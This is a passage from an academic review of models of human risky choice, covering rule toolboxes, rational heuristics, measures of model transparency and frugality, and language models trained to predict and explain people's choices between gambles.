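A companion study, *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026), builds a toolbox that makes predictions from twelve rules, most of them the same as the eight above or variants of them. Each rule recommends one gamble or abstains, and the model gives it a weight that depends on twelve features of the problem, such as the expected values. The probability of choosing the left gamble is the total weight of the rules that recommend it, divided by the total weight of all the rules that make a recommendation. For example, if salience (weight 2) and left (weight 1) recommend the left gamble, regret and right (weight 1 each) recommend the right one, and the other rules abstain, the model predicts that 60% of people will choose the left gamble.

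Seror tested the model on 9,831 problems from the large experiment by Peterson and colleagues.

| Model | Mean squared error on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a utility function learned by a neural network | 0.0222 |
| Random rule model | 0.0117 |
| Mixture of theories, the best neural network | 0.0114 |

The random rule model predicted almost as well as the best network. It also predicted well on data from a different experiment, where the network did much worse. When Seror shuffled the data to remove any real pattern, the network could still fit part of it but the random rule model could not.

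This is the best predictive result for a toolbox of simple rules on gambles, but the toolbox as a whole is not simple, because the weights on its parameter-free rules add 143 free parameters. The two rules that always choose the left or the right option also received about half the total weight. Seror attributes this to inattention among online participants, but mixing these two rules works much like the random error in a utility model. The model predicts only choice shares, which cannot show whether individuals switch between rules or different people always use different ones.

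### Heuristics as the best use of limited thinking

All these tests treat maximising and following a rule as rival explanations, but another line of research derives the rules by maximising. Suppose there are six closed boxes, each equally likely to contain £100 or nothing. A person may keep one box and can pay to look inside any of them first. Taking an unopened box is worth £50 on average. Someone who pays for one look will find £100 half the time and can otherwise take an unopened box, so the look raises the average to £75. If a look costs less than £25, the best policy is to open boxes until one contains £100 or only one is left; if it costs more, it is best to pick a box at random. The calculation produces Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, and shows the cost per look at which the rule stops being worthwhile.

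Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, did this for a harder task. People chose among six gambles with four possible outcomes. They could see the probability of each outcome but had to pay to uncover each payoff. The researchers used machine learning to search for the policy with the best balance between winnings and fees in 50 versions of the task. In some versions, the search found strategies that psychologists already knew, including weighted adding and a form of take-the-best that uncovers only the payoffs for the most probable outcome. The search also found two new rules. In one, a person checks the payoffs for the most probable outcome one at a time and stops at the first that is high enough.

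The researchers then gave the task to 2,368 people. Their clicks fell into the same four patterns, plus a fifth in which people chose without looking at anything. People also changed strategy in the predicted directions. For example, they used take-the-best more often when one outcome was much more probable than the others. But they generally uncovered too little information, and when the outcomes were about equally probable, they often guessed even though the best policy was to look further.

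*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) reports a related result for tasks in which people learn what each option pays by trying it. Learning algorithms with limited resources accounted for the participants as a group better than either of two standard strategies for exploring the options did alone.

In this work, optimisation explains why a heuristic suits a task, and the heuristic describes what the person does. Someone who stops at the first good payoff may have learned to do so from experience, without calculating that it was best. This division removes part of the conflict between the two kinds of model, but CPT and the priority heuristic still conflict because they predict different choices between the same gambles.

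Deriving a rule this way can also add flexibility. Krueger and colleagues charged a known fee for each piece of information, so they could work out the best policy before seeing anyone's choices. When all the information is visible, nobody knows how much payoff a person would give up to avoid a moment's thought. A researcher who estimates this amount from choices adds a free parameter. Varying it can move the prediction from weighted adding, when the amount is small, to guessing, when it is large.

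## Judging how transparent a model is

Two models that fit the same choices equally well can differ in how easily a person can follow them. Competitions that rank models on prediction error alone ignore this difference. In *How to Use a Multicriteria Comparison Procedure to Improve Modeling Competitions*, a comment on the work that introduced BEAST, Harman, Yu and colleagues object to using a single criterion. In *Cognitive operations*, Katsikopoulos assesses models of risky choice on four criteria: predictive power, cognitive processes, transparency and usefulness of output.

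### What transparency means

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues call a model transparent to a group of users if the users can understand, memorise, teach and apply it. The definition goes back to *Classification in the Wild*, a 2020 book by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and others on simple rules for sorting cases.

Under this definition, a model can be transparent to one group and not to another. An economist may find CPT's formulas easy to follow, while a customer in a phone shop could not apply them. The definition also covers only the model as written, not how researchers arrived at it, so the priority heuristic can count as transparent even though the rule does not explain why the threshold is one tenth.

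Other writers define transparency differently. For Katsikopoulos and Canellas, transparency means opening a decision process to scrutiny, and explainability means being able to convey it to the people concerned. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, a study of lending, uses "explainability" for explaining one prediction and "interpretability" for explaining the whole model and its rules. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that a low income led to the refusal without showing how the model would treat anyone else. Anyone who calls a model transparent should make clear which of these they mean.

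### Five questions for any model

A researcher can turn the definition into questions with checkable answers:

- Can someone state the whole model briefly?
- How many numbers does a researcher have to fit?
- How much information and how many operations does one prediction take?
- Can a person work out the prediction unaided?
- Can a person say what would reverse it?

The table shows the answers to these questions for the choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000. CPT uses its 1992 parameter estimates. The neural network is a small invented example with eight inputs (the amounts and probabilities), 50 intermediate units that each combine all the inputs, and one output.

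| | Priority heuristic | CPT | BEAST | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full statement | Three steps | Three formulas and a way of ranking outcomes | Four steps and four sampling tools, one with extra conditions | A list of 501 numbers |
| Fitted numbers | 0, or 1 with an error rate | 5, or 6 with a logit rule | 4 | 501 |
| Information used | Three of six facts | All | All | All |
| Operations | 4 | About 10, half of them powers | Two expected values and several random draws, for each of many simulated people | 450 multiplications and more |
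| Unaided prediction | Yes | With a calculator | No | No |
| What reverses it | A sure amount below 500 | A sure amount below about 2,270, or a chance of winning above about 94% | Rerun the simulation to find out | Try other inputs to find out |

The heuristic does best on every question and the network worst on most, but the order of BEAST and CPT depends on the question. BEAST has fewer fitted parameters, but its predictions take far more work to compute because each one is an average over many simulated people. A researcher who needs an overall ranking has to decide which questions matter for their purpose.

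The last row is especially useful to a critic. The priority heuristic predicts that people will prefer the sure 3,000 to any chance of 4,000 short of certainty, even 99%. CPT predicts that they will take the gamble at 99%, so a researcher could offer people this choice and see which model is right. The point at which CPT's prediction changes is harder to find, because the weighting formula has no simple inverse. That point also depends on the parameter values. With the values that Lopes and Oden estimated, the sure amount would have to fall below about 1,960, instead of 2,270, for CPT to predict the gamble.

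### How much information a model ignores

Brandstätter and colleagues measured one aspect of simplicity, which they call frugality, as the share of the information that a model ignores when making a decision. They count six pieces of information in a choice between two gambles with two outcomes each: the two minimum outcomes, their probabilities and the two maximum outcomes. Minimax uses only the minimum outcomes, so its frugality is 67%. The priority heuristic also needs the largest gain to set its threshold, so it uses three pieces if it stops after one reason, and its frugality is 50%. This falls to 17% after two reasons and 0% after three.

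| Problems in the 2006 contests | Information the priority heuristic ignored |
|---|---|
| Simple gambles | 22% |
| Gambles with five outcomes | 78% |
| Gambles against sure amounts | 31% |
| Random gambles | 15% |

CPT and the other optimisation models ignore nothing, so they score 0% on every set.

The heuristic scores high on five-outcome gambles mainly because these gambles contain so much information. Two of them contain 20 pieces, and the heuristic never uses more than eight, so it would ignore at least 60% even if every choice required all four reasons. On the other 170 problems, it ignored an average of about 21%.

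The scores also depend on what counts as a separate piece of information. If the probabilities of the maximum outcomes count separately, a two-outcome choice has eight pieces of information, and the heuristic's frugality after one reason rises from 50% to 63%. Brandstätter and colleagues chose not to count them separately, which gives their heuristic the lower score.

Frugality leaves out the reading stage, in which a person looks at all the information to find the relevant facts. Brandstätter and colleagues exclude this stage because they assume that all the models share it. A high frugality score therefore doesn't mean that people look at only a little information.

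Frugality also doesn't measure the work a person does with the facts. Guessing scores 100%, while expected value, CPT and a neural network all score 0%, although many people could calculate an expected value on paper. Tallying also scores 0% on two-outcome gambles, even though it only requires counting points.

### Testing whether people understand a model

Researchers could test transparency directly by following the four-part definition. They could teach the priority heuristic to one group and CPT to another, give everyone a calculator, and ask them to predict choices between new gambles and say what would reverse each prediction. A week later, they could repeat the test without notes and have each person teach the model to someone new. They should also check whether people who understand a model make better decisions with it, which is not guaranteed.

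The older evidence is less direct. In a 2015 comparison of credit-scoring methods, Lessmann and colleagues wrote that many business leaders find it counterintuitive to use many models when a significant minority give contradictory answers. This could also hinder the use of the averages of many choice models that predicted well for gambles and games. Katsikopoulos and colleagues warn that practitioners adjust a model's output more when the model isn't transparent, and may count the same predictor twice. For example, a manager might lower a sales forecast because of a holiday that the model had already included.

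Katsikopoulos and Canellas cite a 2019 study of judges in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. These results show that a score can change decisions without improving their outcome. Finding out whether a clearer model would have helped would require comparing judges who had clear scores with judges who had opaque ones.

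Transparency may mislead users. *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* studied the bias that transparency induces in people who work with an AI system, and how susceptibility to this bias depends on personality. A test of a transparent model should therefore include cases where the model is wrong, to see whether users notice.

### What clarity is good for

A clearly stated model is easier to criticise. The priority heuristic specifies exactly which facts do not matter, so Hilbig and Fiedler could build problems on which it fails. CPT takes more arithmetic, but its formulas are also precise enough that Birnbaum could find choices that contradict it whatever its parameters.

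Clarity also helps people correct errors. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. To predict that the classifier will fail on a dog in snow, someone needs to know this and not just how accurate it is. Similarly, a manager who uses the nine-month recency rule can make an exception for a customer who shops once a year.

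Katsikopoulos and Canellas also argue that people need to understand decisions made about them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court consulted a risk score from an algorithm, COMPAS, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The algorithm was proprietary, so Loomis could not inspect its logic or challenge it, and the state's Supreme Court denied his appeal. The case supports disclosure more than simplicity, since a secret three-line rule would have been just as hard to challenge.

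A clearer model may be less accurate, but the loss can be small. The flu forecast that repeats the latest official figure had an average error of 0.20 percentage points. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that adding 44% of the latest change to that figure reduced the error to 0.17. The more accurate model needs one fitted number and is still easy to teach.

### Why a readable model can still mislead

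The fact that a rule is easy to understand is not evidence that people use it. The priority heuristic takes only a few minutes to learn, but four out of five choices went against it when no other reason supported its prediction. The rule's clarity did make this failure easier to find.

Defenders of CPT can also point out that its parameters have meanings. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used a four-parameter model based on prospect theory to compare risky choices by people and by language models. A reader can learn something from four such parameters that they could not learn from hundreds of network weights.

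This works only if the choices determine the parameters. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which also fitted prospect theory to language models' choices, notes that questions with only gains or only losses cannot identify loss aversion on their own. It also does not interpret loss aversion, or the difference in curvature between gains and losses, when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices, because with so few inconsistent choices, many parameter values fit almost equally well. Even a precise estimate can be misinterpreted. For example, the same simulated heuristic appeared three times as sensitive to probability in one set of problems as in another.

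A toolbox of simple tools can still be hard to follow, as with Seror's random rule model, which has 143 free parameters. If the salience rule favours the left gamble and the regret rule favours the right one, a reader who knows both rules still cannot tell which gamble more people will choose. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept a similar point about epidemic models, in which simple rules can interact in complex ways.

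A toolbox can avoid this problem if it has a short rule for choosing between tools. For example, people might use the priority heuristic only when the expected values are close, as Brandstätter and colleagues suggested, and otherwise choose the option with the higher expected value. This whole toolbox can be described in one sentence, and a person can still work out its predictions by hand.

### Theories written by language models

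Peterson, Griffiths and a co-author argue from results in computational learning theory that converting an accurate trained network into a readable model that predicts equally well is sometimes intractable. Several groups have instead used language models to produce the readable model.

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason in words about a pair of gambles before estimating the share of people who would choose each. They trained it on 13,102 problems from the large experiment by Peterson and colleagues, rewarding estimates close to the observed shares, and tested it on 1,462 other problems.

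| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best neural network in the original study | 0.0113 |
| Language model trained to predict without reasoning | 0.0144 |
| Language model trained to reason first | 0.0148 |
| Prospect theory combined with a neural network, original study | 0.0204 |
| Language model before training | 0.0694 |

The reasoning model's estimates were typically off by about 12 percentage points. It was almost as accurate when it wrote out its reasoning as when it predicted directly. Its explanations mostly mentioned expected value and risk aversion.

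Zhu and colleagues swapped the reasoning between the trained and untrained models to test whether it affected their predictions. The untrained model's error fell to 0.021 when it continued from the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose to 0.070 when it continued from the untrained model's. The reasoning text therefore influences the prediction, although the text can also reveal the answer it is leading to.

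Another test by Zhu and colleagues shows that a model can predict choices accurately while its explanations are mostly about irrelevant factors. They replaced the human data with artificial choices that depended only on each gamble's complexity, meaning how many outcomes it had. The model learned to predict these choices well, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about sixth place among the ideas in its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the instructions still described the task as predicting human choices.

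In a small experiment, 20 students and researchers each compared ten pairs of explanations, one from a trained model and one from an untrained model, and judged which was more reasonable. They preferred the trained model's explanation in 61.5% of cases. They did not have to predict any choices from the explanations, so the experiment did not test whether they had understood a model.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it. A system that predicts well and then invents a plausible reason would succeed at the first two. To show that a system explains choices, researchers would have to state what the explanation is about and find evidence that a system that only invents reasons could not match. If the explanation is that people ignored the probabilities, for example,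 researchers could test it by recording eye movements or changing the probabilities. Wang regards reasoning that improves predictions as stronger evidence than plausibility alone, but notes that a text can faithfully reflect a language model's calculation without reflecting a person's.

A language model can also write one theory for all the choices instead of a new explanation for each problem. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write theories as short programs. Their system rejects programs that use information a person would not yet have, such as the result of a later trial. It also checks for parameters that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to simplify the program. In a planning task, the best programs had an average BIC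 of about 221 for new participants, compared with 255 for the better of two standard models. They also did better on average in a learning task and a memory task. None of the tasks involved described gambles, but the check for correlated parameters addresses a problem that CPT also has.

The system built by Jagadish and colleagues writes its theories in both ordinary language and code. It describes the winning theory for yes-or-no cues, weighted adding with a power, as one in which "subjective cue weights are a power function of the provided validities". The theory has as few as three parameters.

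For cues on a rating scale, the system ended with two theories that had the same average error of 0.018. In one, each extra point on the scale adds less than the one before. In the other, people treat every rating at or above a threshold as good and every lower rating as bad. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the theory of diminishing returns because it predicted a nearly even split for 20% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

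In a follow-up experiment, Jagadish and colleagues found support for diminishing returns over weighted adding, tallying and take-the-best, but they did not compare it with the threshold theory. With a threshold of 1, that theory also predicts that people will prefer an advantage of 1 against 0 to one of 5 against 4. In another part of the follow-up, they moved the ratings higher up the scale, which should weaken preferences if returns diminish. The share choosing the favoured option fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%.

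Jagadish and colleagues also acknowledge that their system checks whether a program runs and predicts the data, but not whether it does what the accompanying sentence describes. Anyone who wants to use one of these theories should therefore read the program too, and work through a few choices by hand to check that it matches the sentence.
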